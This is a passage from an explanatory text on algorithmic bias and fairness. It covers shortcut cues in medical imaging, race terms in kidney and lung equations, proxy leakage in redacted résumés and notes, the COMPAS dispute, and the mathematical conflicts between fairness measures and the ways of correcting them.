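Real models have made similar mistakes. One learned to associate doctors' pen marks on the skin with malignancy, and produced 40% more false positives when they were present. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that a network could identify the hospital system that took an X-ray almost perfectly. Pneumonia was far more common at some hospitals than at others, so recognising the hospital helped it predict the diagnosis. In three of five comparisons, the pneumonia model did significantly worse at outside hospitals. Other models have detected a collapsed lung partly by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it, but patients who still need the diagnosis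 don't yet have a drain.

Researchers found many of these cues by inspecting images by hand. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, present a more systematic method called G-AUDIT, which Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed to check a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. For each recorded property, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, it measures utility, how much the property reveals about the label, and detectability, how well a program can recover the property from the image itself. A property is most dangerous when both are high. Here are some of the results for a public set of 25,331 skin-lesion images:

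| Property | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's original size is a clue to the camera or clinic it came from, and the audit could still detect it after every image was resized to the same dimensions. To estimate how much such a cue could hurt a model's performance, Drenkow and colleagues planted an artificial cue with the same utility and made it fully detectable. In the worst case, a model relying on such a cue would lose about 0.2 AUC once the cue was gone, enough to turn a good diagnostic model into a poor one.

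Skin colour does not help predict the diagnosis in this dataset, so a model cannot use it as a shortcut. A model trained on the data could still perform worse on dark skin, because performance also depends on how many images of dark skin the dataset contains. A similar caveat applies to an audit of doctors' notes, where clinical specialty was a stronger cue than the patient's race or sex for two of three tasks that involved spotting stigmatising language. About 95% of the paediatric patients were Black and all of the obstetric patients were female, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex.

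In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) planted nearly invisible marks in medical images, and an earlier version of the method reliably found them. The audit's main limitation is that it can only examine recorded properties. The records of the skin-lesion dataset, for example, include image size but not rulers or pen marks. A high score is only a warning about what a model might learn, so developers still need to check the trained model, for instance by removing the cue from an image and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

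### Chest X-rays and the move to a new hospital

Chest X-rays became the main test case for fairness in medical imaging after Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) published *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*. They trained models on three large public collections of X-rays and measured how often each model classified an ill patient as healthy. The models made this error more often for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and those insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. The error rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

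Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, since women made up at least two-fifths of each collection. The labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports, may also be partly responsible. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms* that the test data came from the same sources as the training data and so shared any bias in them. If radiologists had overlooked more illness in one group, some of the model's apparent errors could be label errors, and some of its real errors would go undetected.

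Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) partly meet this objection in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* by comparing models with doctors. They tested models that learn from images paired with text rather than from a list of diagnoses. Across five image collections from several countries, the models underdiagnosed marginalised groups more than board-certified radiologists did, and Black women fared especially badly. Newer training methods had not removed the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported.

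Developers can shrink such gaps, but the improvement may not last when a model is used at another hospital. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* that models can infer a patient's race from an X-ray. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that models that encoded more about race, sex or age tended to have larger gaps in error rates between patient groups. Correction methods reduced these gaps with little loss of accuracy on patients from the original source, but the corrected models were often no longer the fairest on data from other hospitals.

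A correction for bias is fitted to the patients, scanners and disease rates at the site that supplied the data, and all of these can differ at the next hospital. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that models chosen because they encoded little about patients' demographics tended to be fairer at new sites than models chosen for their small fairness gaps at the original site. For a hospital considering a purchase, a vendor's evidence that a model is fair elsewhere is therefore weak evidence that it will be fair for the hospital's own patients.

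### Error gaps in face recognition

Outside medicine, the most influential evidence on under-representation came from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Two standard collections of faces were about 80% and 86% light-skinned, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set of 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

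Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*, after the three companies released new versions. Errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Two other companies' products, which the first audit did not cover, misclassified 22.5% and 31.4% of these women. The three companies evidently acted because of the publicity, although an outside test can't separate the effect of new training data from that of other changes.

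Police and border agencies want systems that recognise a person, which is a different task from guessing gender. NIST tested recognition in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), running 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. When the algorithms compared two photographs, false positives (matches between different people) were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for White ones. Missed matches varied much less between groups.

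Many algorithms developed in Asia showed no such dramatic gap between Asian and White faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters. The gaps also differed widely between products, and some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database were among the most equitable. NIST now publishes ongoing results for each submitted algorithm by sex, age and region of birth, so buyers can look up a particular algorithm rather than rely on an industry average. The number of false matches in practice also depends on the match threshold, which British police have had to choose for their own searches.

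### When more data closes a gap

Extra data from a neglected group works best when the sensor and labels are reliable for that group and the model can learn the group's pattern. Daneshjou and colleagues met these conditions when they further trained the skin-disease programs on diverse images with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses, which closed the performance gap between light and dark skin. Label quality mattered as much as the mix of skin tones, because dermatologists, whose opinions often serve as labels, were less accurate on photographs of dark skin. A larger collection labelled by eye could have trained the programs to make the same mistakes.

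Collecting more readings from a faulty oximeter would not correct its bias. Da Silva and colleagues trace the bias to calibration on too narrow a population, which suggests recalibrating the device on a more diverse one. But a single calibration for everyone would still be a compromise between light and dark skin. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, attribute the bias to the light source instead. They propose using light of a single wavelength, because ordinary oximeters emit a band of wavelengths that skin pigment filters unevenly. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* reports a pilot study in which a laser prototype showed almost no difference by pigmentation. If larger studies confirm this, a new sensor would correct the readings for every model that uses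 them, although past records would still contain the old error.

Correcting a misleading cue requires different data, not just more of it. Another 10,000 images from the same two skin clinics would strengthen the link between rulers and cancer. Developers would need to add images of harmless lesions with rulers and cancers without them, so that the ruler no longer predicts cancer. They could also crop out the rulers, but cropping wouldn't remove a difference in camera quality that affects the whole image.

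Da Silva and colleagues would accept synthetic data temporarily where real examples are scarce, but not as a substitute for them. A program that generates pictures of a disease on dark skin has to learn from real pictures what the disease looks like there. If it was trained on only a few, it may repeat them or copy the appearance of the disease on light skin.

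## Whether a model should be given a person's race or sex

Developers can include a person's race or sex among a model's inputs or leave it out. Leaving it out may not prevent discrimination, because a model can often infer the missing attribute from other data, and it makes some predictions less accurate. Medicine has tried both approaches. Doctors relied for decades on simple equations with a race term, but *From Recommendation to Reality* (Vyas and Levy, 2026) counts at least eight clinical algorithms that have lost their race adjustment since 2020.

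### The race term in kidney tests

Kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood. Measuring how fast the kidneys filter is difficult, so laboratories estimate the rate from the creatinine level. This estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) is given in millilitres per minute for a standard body size, and a low number means poor kidney function.

From 1999, the standard equations for estimating kidney function raised the estimate for Black patients. The two most widely used equations multiplied it by 1.210 and 1.159, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access*. Some studies had found higher creatinine in Black participants than in others whose kidneys filtered equally well. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle on average. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi,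 Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) calls this a misconception without evidence.

For a woman with creatinine above 0.7 mg/dL, the 2009 equation was:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.7)<sup>−1.209</sup> × 0.9929<sup>age</sup> × 1.018 × 1.159 (if Black)

Under the kidney function equation that was replaced in 2021, a 55-year-old woman with a creatinine of 2.8 would have an eGFR of 18 if she was White and 21 if she was Black. In the US, patients who are not yet on dialysis begin to build up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to 20. At 55, a White woman would reach that point when her creatinine was about 2.6, and a Black woman only when it was about 2.9. The new equation has no race term and gives both women an eGFR of 19 at a creatinine of 2.8.

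According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the change came from a task force of two US kidney organisations, which from September 2020 to June 2021 compared 26 ways of estimating kidney function. Critics of the race term objected that race is a social category and that it was unclear how to apply a yes-or-no multiplier to people of mixed descent. In a later check against measured filtration, the 2009 equation also overestimated Black patients' kidney function by a median of 3.7 points.

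The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US waiting list, required race-free estimates of kidney function from July 2022. In January 2023 it also ordered hospitals to search old records for Black patients who would have qualified sooner, and to credit them with the lost time. HCPLive reports that 21,119 candidates received a median credit of 1.7 years. Black candidates' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the policy began, then declined slowly, in parallel with everyone else's. By June 2025, 7,484 of the credited patients had received a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

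Moving one person up a waiting list moves someone else down. The transplant rate for other candidates did not change significantly, but the data are compatible with a fall of up to 1.8 per 1,000 listings. Since other candidates outnumbered Black candidates by more than two to one, a fall of that size would have offset much of the gain.

### What race-neutral lung tests change

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. Doctors compare the result with the value expected for a healthy non-smoker of the same age, height and sex. In 2012, the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, published equations that also used race. They set a lower expected value for Black people, so the same result looked healthier in a Black patient than in a White one. The group's 2022 equations omit race.

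In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the newer equations made the recorded disease more severe for 22.8% of Black patients and less severe for 19.3% of White patients. Nobody's lungs had changed, but many decisions depend on these results. A nationwide switch to the new equations could have the following effects in the US:

| Outcome | Black people | White people |
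|---|---|---|
| Findings of reduced lung function without blocked airways | 141% more | 69% fewer |
| Disability payments to veterans, per year | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |
| Workers exposed to dust or fumes whose lungs would disqualify them from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |

These are projections, and most of the workers in the last row will never apply to be firefighters. Still, the same recalculation could entitle a Black veteran to a larger pension but also disqualify him from a job. Some White veterans would lose part of their payments.

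Whether to use race is harder to judge in surgery. Before removing part of a lung to treat cancer, surgeons estimate how much lung function the patient will have left. In an experiment, 225 US surgeons each read about the same hypothetical patient, with this figure calculated in one of three ways. The equation for Black patients gave 49% of the expected value, and 79% of the surgeons who saw this figure recommended removing a whole lobe of the lung. The race-neutral equation gave 42%, and only 53% recommended the operation. Using the race-neutral equation could therefore lead some Black patients to lose a chance of a cure, while others might avoid an operation that was riskier than their doctors had realised.

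The race-specific and race-neutral equations for lung function predict symptoms, hospital admissions and deaths about equally well overall, so this comparison can't show which is right. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* offers better evidence because it followed patients at one centre whom the race-neutral equation reclassified. The lung function of Black patients newly labelled abnormal changed over time much like that of Black patients whom both equations labelled abnormal. White patients newly labelled normal likewise resembled those whom both equations labelled normal.

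That supports the new diagnoses, but surgeons may need to change their cut-offs. Sheshadri, Rajaram and Baugh found that the choice of equation made no meaningful difference to the link between lung function and complications after a lung lobe was removed. A patient's surgical risk is the same whichever equation the laboratory uses, so a hospital that changes the equation but not the cut-off may turn away patients it would previously have operated on safely.

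### Why deleting the attribute often fails

The cost-prediction program that understated Black patients' illness did not use race as an input, so leaving race out does not guarantee that a model will be unbiased. A model can also infer a person's race or sex from many weak clues. Suppose half of all applicants for a job are women, and three particular words each appear twice as often in women's résumés as in men's. If the words occur independently within each sex, a résumé that contains all three is eight times as likely to come from a woman as from a man, a probability of 89%, even with the applicant's name deleted.

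Medical images may contain clues to a patient's race that people can't see. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) reported in *Reading Race* that AI models can recognise a patient's race from scans and X-rays. The 2022 journal version is usually cited as Gichoya and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues point out that nobody had programmed this ability or expected it. Because the models need only the image, removing race from the patient's file doesn't stop them from inferring it.

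Adam, Yang and Cato (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, removed explicit mentions of race from clinical notes and found that models could still identify the race patients had reported. Human experts who read the same notes could not, so a hospital can't rely on human readers to check whether redaction has worked. In a simulation, models trained on the redacted notes still reproduced existing biases in treatment.

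Employers often redact résumés in the hope of fairer hiring. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) removed names, gendered words and hobbies, but two models could still tell men's résumés from women's, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.82. Hiding gender completely required removing so much from the résumés that the screening model became useless.

Recent work has examined which clues remain. *Beyond the Name* (2026) used 620 résumés and listed the same languages in every version, so that languages could not reveal a person's background. LLMs still recovered the applicants' background from the prose at a rate of 0.757. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender could be recovered from anonymised German résumés with an accuracy of 0.825 for those written by ChatGPT and 0.877 for those written by Gemini, while ethnicity left only weak traces. The most consistent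 sign of a woman's résumé was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker. Because LLMs wrote these résumés, the result may reflect how the models describe women more than how women describe themselves.

A detail can also cause a disparity without revealing anyone's race. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 details that should not affect how urgently a patient needs care, such as insurance, neighbourhood and means of transport. Zhang gave 220 emergency department records to gpt-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, and asked it to rate each patient's urgency on the five-level scale that most US emergency departments use. The model rated each case without the added detail, with a favourable version of it and with an unfavourable one.

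For about three-quarters of the details, the favourable and unfavourable versions led to significantly different ratings. Arriving by ambulance led to patients being rated as more urgent. In the hospital's records, White patients were more likely than equally urgent Black patients to come by ambulance, so a model that relied on this detail would tend to put White patients ahead in the queue.

The experiment did not test a blind model, because the prompts also stated each patient's race. The ambulance sentence mentioned a delay in finding transport, which might itself suggest a sicker patient. Some of the other details, such as a recent hospital stay, can matter medically. Ambulance arrival is often a useful sign of urgency too, so it is hard to decide whether to delete it. Removing every detail that differs by race would leave a triage nurse or a model with very little information.

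### The case for keeping race or sex in a model

If two groups have different risks and the other inputs don't explain the difference, a model that isn't given each person's group will predict close to the average risk for both. Suppose 800 people from group A and 200 from group B have identical records, but 10% of group A and 20% of group B will develop a disease. The model will predict 12% for everyone, because 120 of the 1,000 will fall ill. If a clinic offers screening to anyone above 15%, nobody will be screened. A model given each person's group would predict 20% for group B, and the clinic would screen those 200 people, including 40 of the 120 who will fall ill.

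The kidney equations show this trade-off in real patients. NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, from the US government's kidney research institute, compares estimates with directly measured filtration rates. These are the median errors, in eGFR points:

| Blood marker and equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race (2009) | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Creatinine, without race (2021) | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
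| Cystatin C, without race (2012) | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low |
| Both markers, without race (2021) | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

Removing race from the equation that estimates kidney function from creatinine more than doubled the gap between its errors for Black patients and for everyone else. The equation used to overestimate Black patients' kidney function and now underestimates it. It overestimates kidney function in other patients, which can delay a diagnosis.

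*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* objects to the 2021 equation because it is less well calibrated across groups than the 2009 equation. Under the 2009 equation, an eGFR of 75 meant about the same measured filtration rate in Black patients as in others, but under the 2021 equation it means quite different rates. The paper also objects that the task force pushed for immediate adoption and left no room for debate.

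The objection is correct about calibration, but the two kinds of error don't have equal consequences. Black Americans are more than three times as likely as White Americans to develop kidney failure, and the old error kept some of them off the transplant list. An estimate that is slightly too low gets them to a specialist sooner, though it may also affect drug doses. NIDDK considers the new bias small enough for routine decisions. That is a judgement about which mistakes are worse, and a non-Black patient whose kidney disease goes unnoticed could reasonably dispute it.

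Sex raises the same issue but has caused less upheaval. The 2021 kidney equation still includes sex, which changes the result much more than race did. For a creatinine of 2.8 at age 55, the equation gives an eGFR of 26 for a man and 19 for a woman. Women have less muscle on average and so produce less creatinine, so the same blood level indicates weaker kidneys.

A developer can include an attribute in a model without using it in every calculation. The benefit of screening a smoker for lung cancer depends partly on how long that person would otherwise live. A model that predicts a shorter life for Black smokers will therefore estimate less benefit from screening them, and penalise them for an existing disadvantage. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* examines a way to avoid this. The model still includes race, but it calculates a minority patient's life expectancy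 a second time as if the patient were White, then uses the higher figure.

### Measuring the cause instead

Even where risks differ between groups, race may only be a proxy for something a doctor could measure. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* makes this argument about lung tests. Childhood pollution, poor nutrition and unequal health care can all reduce lung function, and race is a poor proxy for any of them. Two Black patients of the same height may have grown up with very different levels of air pollution, but the old equations made the same adjustment for race in both cases.

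A race adjustment can also hide the harm, because the expected values come from people who seem healthy. If pollution has reduced lung function throughout a group, the group's average will be low even among members without a diagnosis, and an equation that treats this average as normal for the group will miss the damage.

Kidney function can already be measured better with cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys filter from the blood. Equations that include it depend much less on race. In the table, the equation that uses both markers without race has a gap of about three points between groups, similar to the gap for the old creatinine equation with race. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* supports this with data from adults in England who had moderate kidney disease. The 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate in Black participants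 than in White ones, but the study found no evidence of such a difference for any equation that used cystatin C.

In the English data, removing the old multiplier from the earlier equations did not significantly reduce their accuracy in Black participants, so an adjustment derived mostly from Americans may be of little use elsewhere. Pottel, Björk and colleagues left out both race and sex in *Cystatin C–Based Equation to Estimate GFR*. Their equation was more accurate than commonly used ones in groups from Europe, the United States and Africa.

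NIDDK recommends testing both creatinine and cystatin C when possible, especially if a patient is close to a treatment threshold. Many other predictions have no equivalent of cystatin C, and hospital records rarely include a patient's childhood exposure to air pollution. Without such measurements, the developer has to compare versions of the model with and without the attribute, using an outcome that does not depend on the equation, and check which patients each version misses or wrongly flags.

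### Recording race to check for bias

An organisation can keep race and sex out of a model's inputs and still record them to check its results. Without that record, it can't tell whether the model misses more disease in one group, as the intensive-care alarm did. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* likewise treats hiding gender from a screening model as compatible with testing whether its outcomes are fair to men and women.

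OPTN removed race from the kidney function equation, but it needed records of who was Black to compensate the people the equation had harmed. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* describes the data file it gave hospitals, which listed the Black candidates on their waiting lists.

At the Chicago transplant centre that Obayemi and colleagues studied, however, only 109 of the 274 patients on the list received any time back. For 104 of the others, the hospital could not find the old laboratory results it needed as proof. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings nationally had their waiting time changed. Some of the remaining candidates had never qualified, but others may have missed out because another hospital held their results.

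Audits also depend on how staff record race. In the clinic examined by *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, patients sometimes reported their own race and technicians sometimes guessed it. The "Black" category combined recent immigrants from Africa and the Caribbean with people whose families had lived in the United States for generations. An audit that used this category could find a gap between Black and White patients but miss a larger one within either group. More detailed records would help, within the legal limits on collecting sensitive data. An organisation can store them separately so the model never receives them.

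## Measuring differences between groups, and why the measures conflict

An organisation that records people's race and sex can check how a system performs for each group, but it has to choose what to compare. These are the main measures, for a tool that flags people as ill:

| Measure | What must be the same in every group | The complaint if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Share of all people whom the tool flags | "Fewer of us get a place." |
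| Equal true positive rates | Share of ill people whom the tool flags | "It misses more of our illness." |
| Equal true and false positive rates | Share of ill people whom the tool flags, and share of healthy people whom it flags | "It makes more mistakes about us, whether we're ill or healthy." |
| Equal positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who are ill | "When it flags one of us, it's more often wrong." |
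| Calibration within groups | Share of people who are ill at each score | "The same score means a different risk for us." |

Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups, is the easiest measure to check because the auditor doesn't need to know the true outcomes, such as who is ill. But Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out two faults. A bank could satisfy demographic parity by lending to the most reliable 30% of one group and a random 30% of another. And if the groups repay at different rates, even a perfect prediction of who will repay would fail the test. They propose two alternatives that a perfect prediction would satisfy. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well.

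In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers demographic parity reasonable for hiring or university admissions, where proportional representation may be a legal or institutional goal, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

Calibration is assessed at each score, whereas positive predictive value combines everyone above the threshold, so a score can be perfectly calibrated for both sexes and still have a different positive predictive value for each. For example, if flagged men mostly score just above the threshold and flagged women score far above it, a larger share of the flagged women will be ill.

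### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about these measures concerns COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later criminal records. The county mainly used the scores to decide whether to release people before trial. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted defendants as flagged if they scored above 4, the top of the program's "low" range. It defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years.

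| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as White defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of White defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

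The developer, Northpointe (later renamed equivant), rejected this conclusion "unequivocally" in its *Response to ProPublica*. It said a flag was about as reliable for both races. ProPublica's own counts support this, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged White defendants reoffended. Other researchers found that the scores were also well calibrated.

Both sides calculated correctly, but they divided the number of wrongly flagged defendants by different totals. ProPublica divided the 805 wrongly flagged Black defendants by the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, which gives 45%. Dividing the 805 by all 2,174 flagged Black defendants gives 37%, slightly lower than the 41% for White defendants. The 45% matters more to a defendant who isn't going to reoffend, and the 37% matters more to a judge who has just read a high score.

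ProPublica still found a gap when it used a higher threshold than its original one, which some critics thought was too low. When it counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to receive a false high-risk rating. Differences in criminal history don't fully explain the gap. Chouldechova found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the severity of the charge.

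*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later reported an important mistake in the two-year datasets, which many other studies have reused. The exact percentages may therefore be somewhat inaccurate, but the measures would conflict for any counts in which one group reoffends at a higher rate than the other.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a group has N members and a base rate of p, where the base rate is the share of members who have the outcome. The group has TPR × p × N true positives and FPR × (1 − p) × N false positives, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

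For every true positive there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false positives, where PPV is the positive predictive value. That means:

FPR × (1 − p) × N = [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR × p × N

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × N gives:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here is a tool with a PPV and a TPR of 70% in two groups of 1,000 people:

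| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| True positives | 350 | 140 |
| False positives | 150 | 60 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

In both groups, 30% of the flags are wrong. Group A has more flags, so it has more wrong ones, and they are spread across fewer people.

Chouldechova used this equation to explain the COMPAS figures. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a tool whose flags were equally reliable for both groups could not also have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate for both. These measures conflict unless the groups have equal base rates or the tool never flags anyone wrongly, which makes the false positive rate zero in both groups.

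A developer can still choose which measure to give up. To keep the PPV equal and lower Black defendants' false positive rate to that of White defendants, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. In at least some cases, Chouldechova prefers to let the PPV differ, because even a small difference allows much more freedom to balance the error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and so do people without it. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

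In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, p. If people with the outcome score y on average and people without it score x, then p = p × y + (1 − p) × x. With y = 0.7 and x = 0.3, this is true only when p is 0.5, so a calibrated group with a base rate of 20% can't have the same two averages. Two calibrated groups with different base rates can have the same averages only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means the score is always right.

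Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to satisfying all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to human decision-makers too, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's own estimates of risk would not avoid the conflict.

### What a difference in error rates can show

Error rates can differ between groups even when a court knows everyone's exact risk and treats equal risks equally. Suppose each defendant's risk of reoffending is either 20% or 60%, and the court flags everyone at 60%. Half of group A and a quarter of group B have the higher risk. If each group has 1,000 people, the court would wrongly flag 200 of the 600 people in group A who don't reoffend (33%) and 100 of the 700 in group B (14%).

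Philosophers have used similar cases to argue that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) discusses one in which the rates differ between two sections of students, though neither section seems to be treated unfairly.

These cases assume that the risk estimates are correct. In Broward County, the recorded outcome was arrest, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people recorded as not reoffending may have reoffended without being caught. Suppose two groups reoffend equally often, but police catch a larger share of the offenders in one group. That group will have a higher recorded base rate, and a score perfectly calibrated to the records will wrongly rate its members as riskier than the other group's.

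Very crude predictions can also be calibrated. A lender could assign everyone in a neighbourhood its average risk and ignore their individual finances. The score would be calibrated, but reliable borrowers in a poor area would never get a loan, which would show up as a low true positive rate.

None of the measures can show why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues imagine one score that relies partly on something like a great-great-grandfather's profession, which reveals a person's race but has no other connection to loan repayment, and another that relies on wealth, which affects repayment directly. They prove that the scores, groups and outcomes can have the same statistics in both cases. They therefore recommend using their measures to find possible problems, which someone who knows the field must then investigate. Equal selection rates can also be misleading, because a model could favour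 a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases Ferrara describes cancel out.

### Setting a different threshold for each group

If a gap needs correcting, a developer can set a separate threshold for each group without changing the model. For example, a diagnostic tool might find 90 of 100 ill men but only 70 of 100 ill women. Lowering the women's threshold until the tool finds 90 of the 100 ill women would achieve equal opportunity, but it would also cause more false alarms among women.

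Equalized odds is harder to achieve. If the tool is worse at distinguishing ill people from healthy ones among women than among men, there may be no threshold for women that gives the same true and false positive rates as the men's. Hardt and colleagues solve this by choosing between two thresholds at random for some groups. But the tool can then perform no better for any group than it does for the group it predicts worst.

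They tested the options on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, for a hypothetical lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers don't default. The lender would make the most money with a separate threshold for each race, set purely for profit. This is how much of that profit it would keep under other rules:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
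| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would have repaid, a single threshold made it much harder for Black people to qualify than for White or Asian people. Equal opportunity removed that difference and reduced profit by about 7%. Hardt and colleagues also favor equal opportunity because the lender loses money when it predicts poorly for a group, which gives it a reason to collect better data. Under a single threshold, the lender has little reason to improve those predictions because the applicants bear the harm.

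Setting a separate threshold for each group requires the organisation to know each person's group when it makes the decision. Two people with the same score may get different decisions because of their race or sex, which may be unlawful. Developers can instead build a fairness requirement into training, but *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) notes that this often improves little on standard training.

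### Closing a gap by making one group worse off

A hospital could also equalise true positive rates by finding fewer ill men. All three corrections below would bring the gap to zero:

| | Ill men found | Ill women found | Ill people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 40 |
| Raise the women's rate | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| Meet in the middle | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Lower the men's rate | 70 | 70 | 60 |

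Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call it levelling down when a correction harms the better-served group without that harm helping anyone else. Fairness software tends to do this because developers usually want the most accurate model that has equal rates. Changing the model's least certain predictions reduces accuracy least, so the software flags some borderline cases among women and stops flagging some among men. Finding 90% of the women would mean changing predictions that were more certain.

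Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the software narrowed the gap between groups partly by lowering the better-performing group's rate. They also cite a study of image recognition in which most fairness methods lowered the average true positive rate for every group. Developers can easily miss these drops because they usually report only the gap, not each group's rate.

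In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to make the mix of people who saw a housing advert closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. If half of the eligible audience were men but only 40% of the advert's showings went to men, the mismatch would be 10 percentage points. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran the same adverts with and without Meta's correction. The correction reduced the mismatch but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement's measure counts showings rather than people, so showing an advert repeatedly to the same few users could also improve the figures.

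Imana and colleagues avoided this loss by splitting the advertising budget instead, reaching more people in every group at a lower cost than with Meta's method.

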